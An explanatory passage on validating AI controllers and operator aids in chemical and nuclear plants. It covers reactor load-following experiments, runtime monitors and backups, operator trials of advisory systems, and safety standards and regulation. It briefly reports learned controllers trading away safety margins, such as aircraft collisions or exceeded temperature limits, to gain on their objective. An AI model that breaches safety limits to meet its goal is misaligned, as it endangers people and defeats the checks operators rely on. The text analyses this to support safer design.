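AI control is becoming a standard product. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the latest version of its CENTUM control system went on sale on 19 November 2026 with built-in AI functions and support for AI control. A Yokogawa engineer quoted in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* said that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, could give recommendations but was not yet used for closed-loop control.

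### Learned load-following in a simulated reactor

The experiment that best separates the learned part's performance from the whole system's comes from a nuclear reactor simulator. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, studied load-following, in which a reactor changes its power to match demand on the grid. Their controllers adjust the boron in the cooling water, which absorbs neutrons, by injecting more boron or diluting it. As the power changes, they have to stop too much of it from shifting to one end of the core. The measure is the axial offset:

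(power in the upper half − power in the lower half) ÷ total power.

If the upper half produces 52 per cent of the power and the lower half 48 per cent, the offset is 4 per cent. The safety limit in the study requires the offset to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value.

A conventional model predictive controller, the "expert", stays within this limit by planning 30 minutes ahead. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate it on about 80,000 examples from 260 simulated two-day runs, then added 100 runs to improve the training data. One network design mixed all the inputs from the start, while the other first summarised slow quantities, fast quantities and grid demand separately. A variant of the second design also discouraged overlap within each summary. The researchers tested every network on 1,000 new two-day runs, first as the only controller and then to supply the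 starting guess for the expert's optimiser.

| Controller | Cost relative to expert, alone | Runs within the limit, alone | Runs within the limit, with optimiser | Computing time per run, with optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed inputs | 1.12 | 94.1% | 100% | 292 s |
| Mixed inputs, larger network | 1.15 | 92.2% | 99.6% | 294 s |
| Separate summaries | 1.08 | 97.8% | 100% | 286 s |
| Separate summaries, less overlap | 1.07 | 95.3% | 100% | 293 s |
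| Expert without a network | – | – | 100% | 348 s |

On their own, the networks broke the limit in about 2 to 8 per cent of runs. The network that imitated the expert most closely broke it in 47 runs, while a slightly less accurate one broke it in 22. In one failure, the grid's demand had been rising but suddenly reversed about 15 hours into the run, and the network let the offset fall below −5 per cent.

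When the optimiser was in charge, three of the four networks never exceeded the limit. They also used roughly 15 per cent less computing time than the expert, and saved more when demand changed abruptly. A network in sole control needed only 20 seconds per run, nearly all of it to simulate the reactor, so relying on the optimiser for safety loses most of the possible time saving.

When the optimiser started from the fourth network's guess, the reactor still broke the limit in four of 1,000 runs, although the expert had no failures with its usual starting guess. Beja-Battais and colleagues do not explain these runs. A likely cause is that the problem is irregular enough for a poor guess to leave the optimiser stuck, and it stops after 30 rounds of improvement whether or not it has found an acceptable plan. If so, the learned part can still affect safety. A plant could guard against this by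 checking the final plan separately and, if it breaks a limit, solving again from the usual guess or switching to a backup.

Even with no violations in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per 1,000, or roughly one every two years for a reactor that followed demand all year. The test runs also came from the same random generator as the training runs. They varied the demand and the reactor's xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, but not the plant itself. The code and the reactor model are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

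### A three-tier design for a microreactor

*GURU* describes a more elaborate design from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, intended for a transportable reactor of about 100 kilowatts. The reactor would run without a crew on site, and the person supervising it remotely might lose the connection. Turning the control drums around the core raises or lowers the power, because each drum has one side that reflects neutrons back into the core and another that absorbs them.

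In the first tier, learned models propose drum movements and rank them. The second tier compares the reactor's predicted state with its actual state and demotes the proposal if the two differ too much. The third tier runs about 100 variations of the proposed movement through a simplified physics model and can reject the movement. A high ranking from the first tier cannot override a violated limit, such as the one on fuel temperature. If every proposal fails or the reactor leaves the range in which the physics model is valid, a conventional protective system takes over and alerts the supervisor.

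Most of this is still a plan.

| Part of the design | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Controller that plans drum movements | Working prototype on a simplified reactor model |
| Detector of unusual readings | Prototype, tested with artificial disturbances |
| Neutron calculations behind the reactor model | Compared with published benchmarks |
| Learned model of the whole reactor, trained on detailed physics | Planned |
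| Certified range and error limits for the physics model | Planned |
| Separate physics check that can reject a command | Designed but not measured |

The working controller samples thousands of possible drum movements, calculates the resulting power and temperature with a few equations, and carries out the first step of the best plan. It shows that the calculation can be fast enough for interactive use. But the safety argument depends on the separate physics check, which Grosvenor and colleagues describe as a research target, not a measured result.

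Their measurements from other fields provide only indirect support. When they switched off the fixed rules in a program that prepares aircraft shapes for airflow simulation, its grids captured 85 per cent of the surface's boundary layer, down from 98 per cent. This shows that the rules improved the grids, but it doesn't show that similar rules would stop a reactor from overheating.

A simulation of aircraft teams shows what can happen without a firm limit on how close the aircraft may get. Further training raised the share of successful missions from 56 to 70 per cent, but also raised the share of simulations with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. The controller weighed the distance between aircraft against other objectives, so it could let them get closer to make progress towards the target. A plant optimiser could likewise exceed its temperature limit to increase production unless every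 plan is required to stay within that limit.

If the 100 variations are independent samples of the uncertainty about the reactor and none breaks a limit, engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a violation is below about 3 per cent. A controller that makes many such decisions a day would need much more evidence, or worst-case limits that do not rely on sampling.

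### Faults that disable the controller and the monitor together

All three forms fail if the monitor receives the same wrong information as the controller. Suppose the temperature sensor in the 150 °C example sticks at the normal 140 °C. Neither the controller nor the monitor responds, so a reactor heating at 2 °C a minute passes its limit in five minutes. A second temperature sensor for the monitor would protect against this fault, and a monitor that also acts on pressure would protect against a design fault shared by both sensors.

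The controller and its backup may also share actuators. If the backup cools the reactor through the same valve as the controller, and that valve jams as the vent valve did at Louisville, both fail no matter how early the backup takes over.

Shared knowledge is harder to notice. Grosvenor and colleagues want the simplified physics model that decides to differ in function and construction from the learned model that proposes actions, but they also plan to train the learned models on data from the detailed physics simulations that will establish the simplified model's valid range. If those simulations leave out a physical effect, both the proposal and the check could be wrong about it. The second tier might detect the gap between prediction and reality, but only after the reactor began to behave unexpectedly. A plain temperature trip with its own sensor does not have this weakness, because it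 does not rely on a prediction.

### When the backup cannot recover

Whether a backup works depends on the state of the plant when it takes over. In the stirred reactor, full cooling can bring the temperature down from 39 degrees above the set point but not from 41. Engineers therefore have to show that the backup succeeds from every state in which it might take over, for instance by calculating reachable sets or finding a barrier function. This proof is easier than one about the learned controller, because the backup is usually simple and does not change.

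Temperature alone may not describe that state. A learned controller could feed raw material faster than the material reacts, so that unreacted material builds up while the reactor stays at a normal temperature. If twice the usual amount is present when the monitor takes over at 143.5 °C, the reaction may heat the vessel by 4 °C a minute instead of 2, and the temperature would peak at 156.5 °C. The monitor also needs a limit on the amount of unreacted material, which the plant may have to estimate from the feed rate because no sensor measures it directly.

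Engineers also need a rule for when the learned controller resumes control. If the monitor returns control as soon as the temperature drops below the threshold, the learned controller can drive it up again, and control may switch back and forth between the learned controller and the safety system. Engineers can require the temperature to stay well below the threshold for some time first, or require an operator to find out why the safety system took over.

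### Accidents without a single safe state

A monitor also needs a safe state into which it can bring the plant. A distillation column can return to manual operation, and many chemical reactions stop when the feed and steam stop. The *GURU* design likewise assumes that its protective system can bring the reactor to a state in which the chain reaction stops. Stopping the chain reaction is the right first step for most reactor faults, but the fuel keeps producing heat afterward, so the reactor still needs cooling.

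For some decisions in a severe accident, such as whether to vent a damaged reactor, there may be no prearranged action that is safe. Switching to a backup does not avoid the decision, because the backup's designers would have to choose between venting and waiting before they knew what had failed.

The monitor can still block actions that are wrong in every accident the engineers can think of, but it cannot rank the actions that remain. Blocking an action is also not always the cautious choice. For example, if the monitor blocks a request to vent, the pressure keeps rising. A learned program could suggest what to do, but without a simple backup, the operators would have to judge the suggestion themselves.

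## Testing AI advice to operators in an emergency

A program that only advises operators still needs validation, even if they keep the final decision as the Vienna meeting recommended in 1988. Operators can reject bad advice only if they recognise it in time, and wrong advice may look plausible. Correct advice may also come too late, or operators may ignore it because they have seen too many false warnings. If a program wrongly recommends evacuation once a year and evacuation is really needed once in 20 years, operators see about 20 false warnings for every true one.

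People can take much longer to check advice than a program takes to produce it. The IAEA's report on the Vienna meeting describes a system for monitoring the electrical supplies of the Bugey nuclear plant in France. Its developers designed it to give a diagnosis within 15 seconds of the first alarm. If the Louisville operators had spent 15 seconds of their three and a half minutes waiting for a diagnosis and two minutes checking it against other instruments, they would have had 75 seconds left to get out. The engineers who built an expert system for Germany's SNR-300 reactor accepted that it could not always react fast enough. They left fast changes to the automatic shutdown and concentrated on slow ones, where an operator had "a fair chance to react".

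### Ranking the ways to cool a reactor

*REACTOR* (1982) describes an early expert system, under development at the contractor EG&G Idaho, designed to help operators restore cooling before anyone knew what had gone wrong. The paper distinguishes event-oriented strategies, which identify the accident, from function-oriented ones, which look for lost safety functions and ways to restore them. It also introduced the response tree, a diagram of all the ways to provide one safety function.

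Nelson and Blackman of EG&G Idaho tested response trees on the low-pressure injection system of LOFT, an experimental reactor in Idaho. This system pumps water into the reactor when other cooling systems are unavailable or unsuitable. Operators must assemble a working combination, called a success path, from five kinds of element.

| Element | Choices at LOFT |
|---|---|
| Water source | Borated water storage tank, blowdown suppression tank, pressure reduction sump, blowdown hot leg |
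| Pump | A or B |
| Route | Normal piping on the pump's own side, automatic crosstie or manual crosstie to the other side |
| Injection point | Downcomer, lower plenum or cold leg |
| Heat sink | Heat exchanger A or B, if the water is recirculating |

The complete tree has 144 success paths. The researchers ranked them by rules they worked out with LOFT's operators, and the best path has the lowest number. Paths rank better if their injection point cools the core more effectively or their water source is cleaner. The manual crosstie ranks poorly because somebody has to leave the control room and set valves in the containment basement, which takes a long time.

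When equipment fails, the aid removes every path that needs it and recommends the lowest-numbered path left. In Nelson and Blackman's example, the borated water tank, pump A and the downcomer injection point have all failed, and the best remaining path is 24B. The aid can then add details of that path's components to a general outline to give the operators a procedure for their situation.

This logic is easy to verify. The table lists 13 pieces of equipment that can fail (four water sources, two pumps, two crossties, three injection points and two heat exchangers), so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of working and failed equipment, and a computer can check the recommendation for each. But this check cannot show whether a pump reported as working does work, whether a person can still enter the basement during an accident, or whether operators cool the reactor sooner with the tree than without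 it.

### Trials with reactor operators

In a 1983 trial, 28 reactor operators had to align the injection system and stop a rise in temperature in a simulated reactor. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* describes the colour displays, driven by a computer model of the reactor, and the transparent touch panel for the controls. According to *Response tree evaluation*, the report on this trial, operators did not perform better with the expert system.

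The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If half the operators used the aid, an improvement had to be slightly larger than one standard deviation (the typical spread between operators) for the experimenters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They would probably have detected a dramatic difference.

Nelson and Blackman then tested an enhanced version, the automated response tree system, in a second controlled experiment with trained reactor operators. Their EG&G Idaho report, *Response tree evaluation* (1985), compares the two experiments. The NRC had sponsored both, partly to obtain a technical basis for judging such aids. In the National Academies' *Human-System Interface Design* (1988), a US expert panel still called the validation of these systems a major research problem whose solution was "at present unknown".

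The panel had reason to doubt that more computing helps. One power plant replaced its alarm tiles, which light up in fixed positions on a wall, with a chronological list of alarms. It had to bring the tiles back because operators had been using their positions to recognise patterns. Some computerised procedures had failed because people lost their place in them. That matters in an emergency, when operators follow written procedures that *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes as highly prescriptive. In a 1984 experiment for the NRC, operators did worse when they had a safety display in addition to their control panel. The experimenters advised caution about this result because the control panel was itself a kind of safety display.

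The National Academies panel wanted trials in simulators with operators who had practised with the aid for at least 50 to 100 hours. It also wanted the trials to include unknown faults, faults beyond those the plant was designed for, and many small failures that combine. For 28 operators, the practice alone would take a total of 1,400 to 2,800 hours.

Later trials of diagnostic aids had better results. In 1991 researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested DISKET, a Japanese rule-based expert system, on a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators with DISKET diagnosed faults better but searched much more narrowly than operators without it. A narrow search saves time if the program has pointed to the right area, but a wider search is more likely to find a fault that the rules don't cover.

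Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, compared operators who had a knowledge-based aid with a control group in a model of a conventional control room. The aided operators did better when several things had failed at once and when they had not practised the fault in training. This is encouraging because operators most need help in these conditions. But a fault that is new to the operators may be familiar to the program's developers, so a harder test would use faults that are new to both.

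### When the advice is wrong

Trials in which the aid works properly cannot show how people respond when it fails. Psychologists have studied two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice.

Commission errors, in which people act on a computer's wrong advice, can be very common. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which a computer sometimes gave student volunteers wrong prompts during cockpit tasks. They made errors about 65 per cent of the time, although the flight instruments contradicted the prompts. Licensed operators might do better than students, but the result suggests that people may miss an error even when the correct reading is in front of them.

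*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment closer to plant operation. Participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly for several trials in a row, then without warning either became unavailable or gave a wrong diagnosis. While the aid was right, they diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort than people without one. Losing the aid slowed them down and made them somewhat less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced their accuracy much more. This is an argument for giving plant operators an aid that offers no advice when a novelty detector flags the readings as unfamiliar.

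Training seems to correct only part of operators' over-reliance on a diagnostic aid. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a process simulation. Some saw the aid miss faults during training, and the others only heard that it might. Those who had seen misses later made fewer omission errors, apparently because they had learned to look out for missing alarms, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts and teams, like novices, make both kinds of error, and that training or instructions cannot prevent them. A second operator in the control room is therefore not a dependable check on the aid.

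The amount of work that people hand over also matters. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had participants run an imaginary chemical plant in one of four ways:

- by hand
- by choosing among actions that the program proposed
- by deciding which tasks to delegate to the program
- by supervising full automation

More automation improved performance in normal running but worsened it when the automation failed. People who chose among proposed actions coped with failures about as well as those who worked by hand. This supports the old compromise of keeping AI in an advisory role, as long as the operator weighs the proposals before choosing. An operator who approves every proposal out of habit is closer to someone supervising full automation.

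### Language models and plant procedures

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer questions in ordinary words and draw on documents that nobody has turned into rules. Researchers have begun testing them on plant tasks, but have mostly measured the quality of the answers.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for an experimental heating and cooling rig. Its task was to advise on a start-up from idle to power generation. The developers put the operating limits in the model's instructions, such as 80 °C for the coolant loops and 200 °C for the heaters. The model recommended moving in steps of 5 per cent, holding for 30 seconds after each, and pausing at a rod position of 80 per cent. It also listed the temperatures to watch.

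The paper concludes that such a model can improve operators' decisions and reduce their mental load. Establishing either claim would require comparing operators working with and without the model, and the detail of the advice is no substitute. One successful scenario is also very weak evidence of reliability. By the usual calculation, it supports only the claim that the advice fails in no more than 95 per cent of cases. A start-up is also easy for a human to check, because the operator has half a minute between steps and can stop at any of them.

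Writing limits into a language model's instructions is a weak safeguard, because the model can fail to follow them. A conventional program could compare each recommended setting with the limits before the operator sees it. This check would catch a temperature that is too high, but not a missing step or an action that suits a different accident.

*A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) combines language-model agents with event trees for use in emergencies. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a leak, and branches according to whether each safety function works. The tree is a useful safeguard because engineers can inspect it separately from the model. The demonstration uses a simplified nuclear plant built with Pygame, a set of programming tools for video games. The simulated plant is detailed enough to test whether the agents pick the right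 branch, but not whether their choice would cool a damaged core in time.

A third line of work gives models the US licensing examination for reactor operators. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) does this and examines two ways to prepare the models, further training and looking up reference material before answering. A good score would be evidence that a model knows about reactors. It would not show that the model can handle false readings from a damaged plant, because examination questions state the facts of the case correctly. Human applicants must pass an operating test as well as answer these questions.

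A more informative trial would put a licensed crew in a full-scope simulator with a language model that gives good advice several times and then bad advice. The testers would also have to repeat each scenario, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. If the model recommends the right action in 19 runs out of 20, testers who run the scenario only once will probably miss the failure.

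### Sheltering and evacuation

When a hazard may spread beyond the plant, officials have to decide whether people should stay indoors or leave, usually before they know how much material will escape, when, or where the wind will carry it.

Suppose that people outdoors under a toxic or radioactive cloud would receive a dose of 100 units, and that sheltering reduces it to 50. People who evacuate in time receive no dose, but those still on the road when the cloud reaches them receive all 100 units. If there is a one in five chance that the cloud overtakes the evacuation, evacuating gives an average dose of 20 units, which is 30 less than sheltering.

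That saving applies only if the wind blows towards the town. Evacuation does harm whichever way the wind blows, for example through road accidents and moving hospital patients. Suppose officials judge this harm as bad as 6 units of dose.

| Size of release | Chance of wind towards the town | Average dose saved by leaving | Harm from leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 50% | 15 | 6 | Leave |
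| As estimated | 10% | 3 | 6 | Shelter |
| A tenth of the estimate | 50% | 1.5 | 6 | Shelter |

The aid should display the conditions that would reverse its advice, because an official who sees only the word "evacuate" cannot tell how easily the advice could change. In this example, those conditions are a wind probability below 20 per cent or a release less than 40 per cent of the estimate. The advice also depends on timing, because if the cloud has an even chance of overtaking people as they leave, evacuation does not reduce the average dose and still does harm.

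Testers cannot judge such advice by one outcome, because a sound decision may turn out badly. They can check the weather forecasts against past records. When the aid gives a 50 per cent chance of wind towards the town, the wind should blow that way about half the time. Records of large releases are much rarer, so testers would have to rely more on simulations to check the predicted size and timing of a release. The 6 units cannot be derived from any record, so the authorities have to settle that figure before an accident and let others dispute it.

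In the IAEA report, Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst observed that once the core is damaged, decisions about the containment building, releases and the emergency response can no longer be separated. Suppose one program advises operators to vent the reactor at three o'clock while another plans an evacuation that ends at five. Both can be correct on their own assumptions, yet people could still be on the road under the radioactive cloud. A realistic exercise therefore has to test both programs together, with the people who would use them.

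### Measuring the operator and the aid together

An aid's accuracy is only one of the numbers that determine whether it makes a plant safer. Let a be the probability that the aid is right. Let r be the probability that the operator acts correctly when it is right, and w the same probability when it is wrong. The operator then acts correctly with a probability of

a × r + (1 − a) × w.

Suppose operators working alone are right 90 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the time with correct advice. With wrong advice they are right 35 per cent of the time, like the students in the cockpit experiment. An aid that is right in 95 per cent of cases raises their success rate to about 95 per cent, but one that is right in only 70 per cent lowers it to 79 per cent. The aid has to be right more than about 87 per cent of the time for operators to do better with it than alone.

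The same aid may be above that threshold for common faults but below it for rare accidents. Testers should therefore measure all three probabilities separately for the emergencies that matter, along with the operators' performance without the aid.

Testers have to include wrong advice deliberately, because a good aid seldom gives any. In a clinical experiment with 210 participants, Kücking measured how often they agreed with wrong recommendations from an AI system. In a plant, the time the crew takes to reach the right action also matters, because a crew may correct its mistake too late. Le Blanc and colleagues measured how long the process stayed outside its permitted range. They also gave participants questionnaires about the state of the process, which can show that someone took the right action without understanding the situation.

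Such trials need many crews, because an error surprises a crew only once. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that crews follow wrong advice at most one time in ten would take 29 crews, each rejecting one unexpected error. Trials with licensed crews are often much smaller. Grelle, Lew and colleagues (2017), in *Computerized operator support system and human performance*, used two crews in a full-scale simulator to assess an aid for detecting faults early. Two crews are enough to find problems with a display, but even if both rejected an unexpected error, the trial would show with 95 per cent confidence only that crews follow wrong advice at most 78 per cent of the time.

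Many developers hope that explanations will help operators catch errors. The plan at Bugey was to let operators ask for the chain of rules that led from the plant data to the diagnosis. This should help if operators can check a step in the chain. For example, if an aid recommends pump B because pump A has failed, an operator can look at pump A's flow meter. An explanation helps less if it relies on the same stuck sensor as the advice, or if reading it uses up the time left to act. A language model's explanation is also generated text, and the model can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer.

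The trials with operators do not show whether explanations help, because they compared people with and without an aid, or with different training, rather than with and without an explanation. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) provides indirect evidence from medicine. In its experiments, 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians received both correct and incorrect advice from an AI system. They often made wrong diagnoses because they failed to monitor their own reasoning while assessing the advice. Explaining the system's reasoning does not necessarily correct this failure.

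To test whether explanations help operators judge an aid's advice, a plant could give crews right and wrong advice, with and without an explanation. Suppose the explanation raises their acceptance of right advice from 80 to 90 per cent, and of wrong advice from 50 to 60 per cent. The explanation has made the aid more persuasive without helping crews tell good advice from bad. If acceptance of wrong advice instead falls to 20 per cent, the explanation is helping them tell the difference. Explanations that direct operators to an instrument the aid does not use are probably the most likely to pass this test.

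## What standards and regulators accept

A company that has test results, proofs and operator trials for an AI program still has to persuade an independent assessor or a regulator that this evidence is enough. Assessors of safety systems usually start from IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels. Engineers often cite an entry about AI in the standard's part on software as a reason to keep AI out of safety systems.

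### One row in a table

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has an entry for AI on the fifth row of a table of software design techniques. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the entry's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Nearby rows list ways for a program to cope with faults while it runs, including detecting faults, retrying a failed operation and carrying on with reduced functions. The entry therefore covers AI as a means of correcting faults and does not classify every use of AI.

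Suppose a temperature sensor in a shutdown system fails, and a neural network estimates the missing temperature from other readings so that the system can keep working. The entry applies to this network because it corrects a fault. The entry does not mention a different use, in which a network decides when to trip the reactor based on readings from healthy sensors.

The entry is neutral for SIL 1 and "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Designers may still use a "not recommended" technique, but they should set out their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Under the standard, they also have to justify leaving out a "highly recommended" technique.

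Some engineers read the entry much more broadly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, interprets the standard's key guidance as not recommending AI above SIL 1. The post also quotes a more favourable passage from part 7, according to which AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

The broad reading of the table is wrong, but a designer who relies on the narrow reading must still satisfy the rest of the standard. Developers are expected, for example, to trace each safety requirement through the design to a test and to follow coding rules. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text reviews these techniques one by one. Most of them suit the ordinary software that runs a neural network, but coding rules are very difficult to apply to the trained model, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Tracing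 requirements can fail at the first step. A requirement to detect every pedestrian, for instance, leaves open whether the examples must include someone in a wheelchair. A requirement to detect every loss of cooling likewise leaves open which cases the examples must include.

Ladkin (2024) says in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Ladkin thinks ordinary verification and validation mostly work for AI based on explicit logic. An expert system with readable rules may therefore meet the standard where a neural network cannot.

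The final vote on the first part of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition replaces the general term "artificial intelligence" with three classes of software technology. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft for comment under the same title. In that draft, the standard applies to class I software by itself, and to class II software only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The matching sentence in BSI's draft of the software part is incomplete, so it is unclear how the standard treats classes II and III. The row on fault correction was also under review.

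### Sorting AI by technology and by use

The three classes come from a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical national edition. The report contains guidance and no requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts may still treat it as a description of good practice.

The class depends on whether anyone knows how to check the technology:

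- **Class I:** developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

A simple linear formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand belongs in class I. A formula with learned numbers can also be in class I if engineers have analysed and verified the numbers afterwards, so the single unit with two weights described earlier could be in class I. A network too complex to analyse falls into class II or III. Parts of one program can belong to different classes. For example, the code library that runs a network may be class I while the trained network is class II.

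The second part of the classification is the AI's role. The last column of the table applies each level to a chemical reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with the power to decide | Decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without the power to decide | Looks for faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can act automatically | Suggests the trip's temperature limit during design |
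| B2 | Helps develop a safety function that cannot act automatically | Helps design an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Adjusts the cooling in normal operation |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Predicts product colour on an isolated computer |

Existing methods are enough for class I at every level, and for every class at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs an additional set of requirements. TR 5469 recommends no route for class III at those levels. Developers have to finish training before the system goes into use, except at level D, where learning during operation is possible.

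These rules also apply to some controllers outside the safety system. A learned controller such as the one at Yokkaichi can change how often the safety system has to act, which is the report's own example of level C. A controller that keeps learning during operation therefore falls outside the scheme, even if a conventional shutdown system backs it up. So does a class III controller, which probably includes the language model with 360 million weights that Lee and colleagues trained to change reactor power.

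For class II, the report describes an argument in three stages: collecting data, training, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers decide which properties they need, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the result. For example, the developers of a network that recognises a loss of cooling might require data from at least 100 simulated runs of every cooling fault on the plant's hazard list. They might repeat the training ten times from different starting weights and reject the design if the results vary too much. For the outputs, they might require a proof that a sensor error of up to 3 degrees cannot suppress the warning. They then combine these criteria into one argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

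The 100 runs, the ten repeats and the 3 degrees are invented, and a real company would have to choose its own numbers. Two companies could follow the report carefully and still demand very different amounts of evidence. An assessor would have to judge these choices as well as the results.

### Supervision for AI that existing methods cannot cover

TR 5469 puts a sound architecture ahead of improving the AI alone. It offers three arrangements, which designers can combine. Two are familiar forms of runtime monitor, one that switches to a conventional backup and one that restricts the AI to safe actions. The report warns that crude output limits can restrict the AI so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter, and the plant then gains nothing from using the AI.

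The third arrangement uses several AI components and a vote. Suppose three networks each miss 1 in 100 losses of cooling, and the reactor trips when at least two detect a loss. If their errors are independent, the vote misses about 3 losses in 10,000. But suppose all three learned from the same simulator, which leaves out a type of fault that accounts for half of each network's misses. The vote then misses about 50 in 10,000, or 17 times as many.

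To make shared errors less likely, the report suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It also suggests using simulation to show that the networks do not fail from a common cause, though this evidence is weak if the simulator itself is the source of the shared errors.

A monitor may also be a neural network, but then its developers have to justify its independence from the network it checks. A human can also supervise the system, but TR 5469 warns that a person who takes control without understanding why the system acted as it did can add risk. Its example is a driver who overrides a slow-moving automated car because they have not noticed black ice. A plant operator might likewise override a controller that has cut the feed to a reactor for a good reason.

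Ladkin doubts that the report's description of AI fits adaptive control, in which a neural network modifies commands to the equipment and may keep learning. The wording Ladkin quotes describes a conventional algorithm that queries a learned model and produces an output such as a prediction. An adaptive controller produces commands, which change its next readings. The published edition refers instead to a model and its parameters, which may remove part of the mismatch. But a note in the text acknowledges that the three-stage diagram omits feedback loops. The omission is serious for plant control because a controller's errors can build up through feedback.

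The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements that companies can claim to meet. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, part 1 contains requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI as a development tool. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The specification was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period closed in April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 will refer developers of class II software to it, even though it was unfinished when the edition was nearing its final vote.

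### Nuclear rules and guidance

Standards bind a company only if a law, a licence or a contract refers to them. Nuclear regulation has more force, because a plant cannot operate without a licence.

The US rules for today's power reactors require a licensed operator to be at the controls at all times during operation, and they restrict who may manipulate the controls. They prevent a company from leaving such a reactor to a program, although they were not written with AI in mind. A reactor with no crew on site, like the one in the *GURU* design, would need an exemption or a different set of rules. In May 2026 the NRC proposed separate rules for microreactors, which cover autonomous operation among other subjects. The proposed rules are not binding unless the NRC adopts them in a final rule. Even then, each reactor needs its own licence, and the applicant has to show that its design is safe.

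In October 2024, the NRC published an assessment of gaps where its existing framework does not fit AI. One kind of gap is guidance that assumes a person will carry out an action. If a program takes over that action, a company could follow the guidance fully without producing any evidence about the program. The assessment does not close these gaps or authorize the use of AI.

Also in 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles for developing AI systems. The regulators recommend building on established nuclear engineering practice and matching the scrutiny to the consequences if the AI fails and to how much it does without a human. A program that suggests when to service a pump would need far less evidence than one that moves control rods. TR 5469 instead starts with whether anyone knows how to check the technology. A small network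 that moves control rods might be easy to analyse and still need the greatest scrutiny because of what it controls.

The principles are guidance, so a company may depart from them if it can make its case another way. They are open in principle to AI in safety systems, which specialists who met in 1996 expected regulators to reject. But they do not amount to approval of any installation.

### Other plants in Britain and the European Union

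British law requires a result and mostly leaves the method to the company. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, whatever technology they use. HSE applies this duty to AI and expects companies to assess and control the risks of any use that affects health and safety.

For familiar technology, companies usually meet the duty by following recognised standards. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, reports that there is no generally agreed good practice for AI yet. Companies can instead argue from first principles, which means showing why their particular system is safe without relying on a standard to prove it. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where an accident could be severe and much is uncertain.

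IET organises the argument around ten subjects, including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors, maintenance and ethics. Former inspectors from HSE and the nuclear regulator contributed to the guidance, but it is only advice, and IET warns that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it does not cover every industrial plant. It classes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk. This can include AI in a power station but generally not in a chemical works. AI in a chemical works may still come under the Act in another way, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment.

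Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, log the system's operation and test its accuracy. They also have to make human oversight possible, which includes helping people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that awareness alone will not prevent overreliance. Suppliers in the infrastructure category can assess their own compliance. The Act does not set a maximum probability of failure, so a supplier could complete all the paperwork and still have a system too unreliable for SIL 2.

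These duties were originally due to apply to the infrastructure category from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until supporting standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date. A company should confirm which date is in force before making plans.

### A safety case for a learned cooling controller

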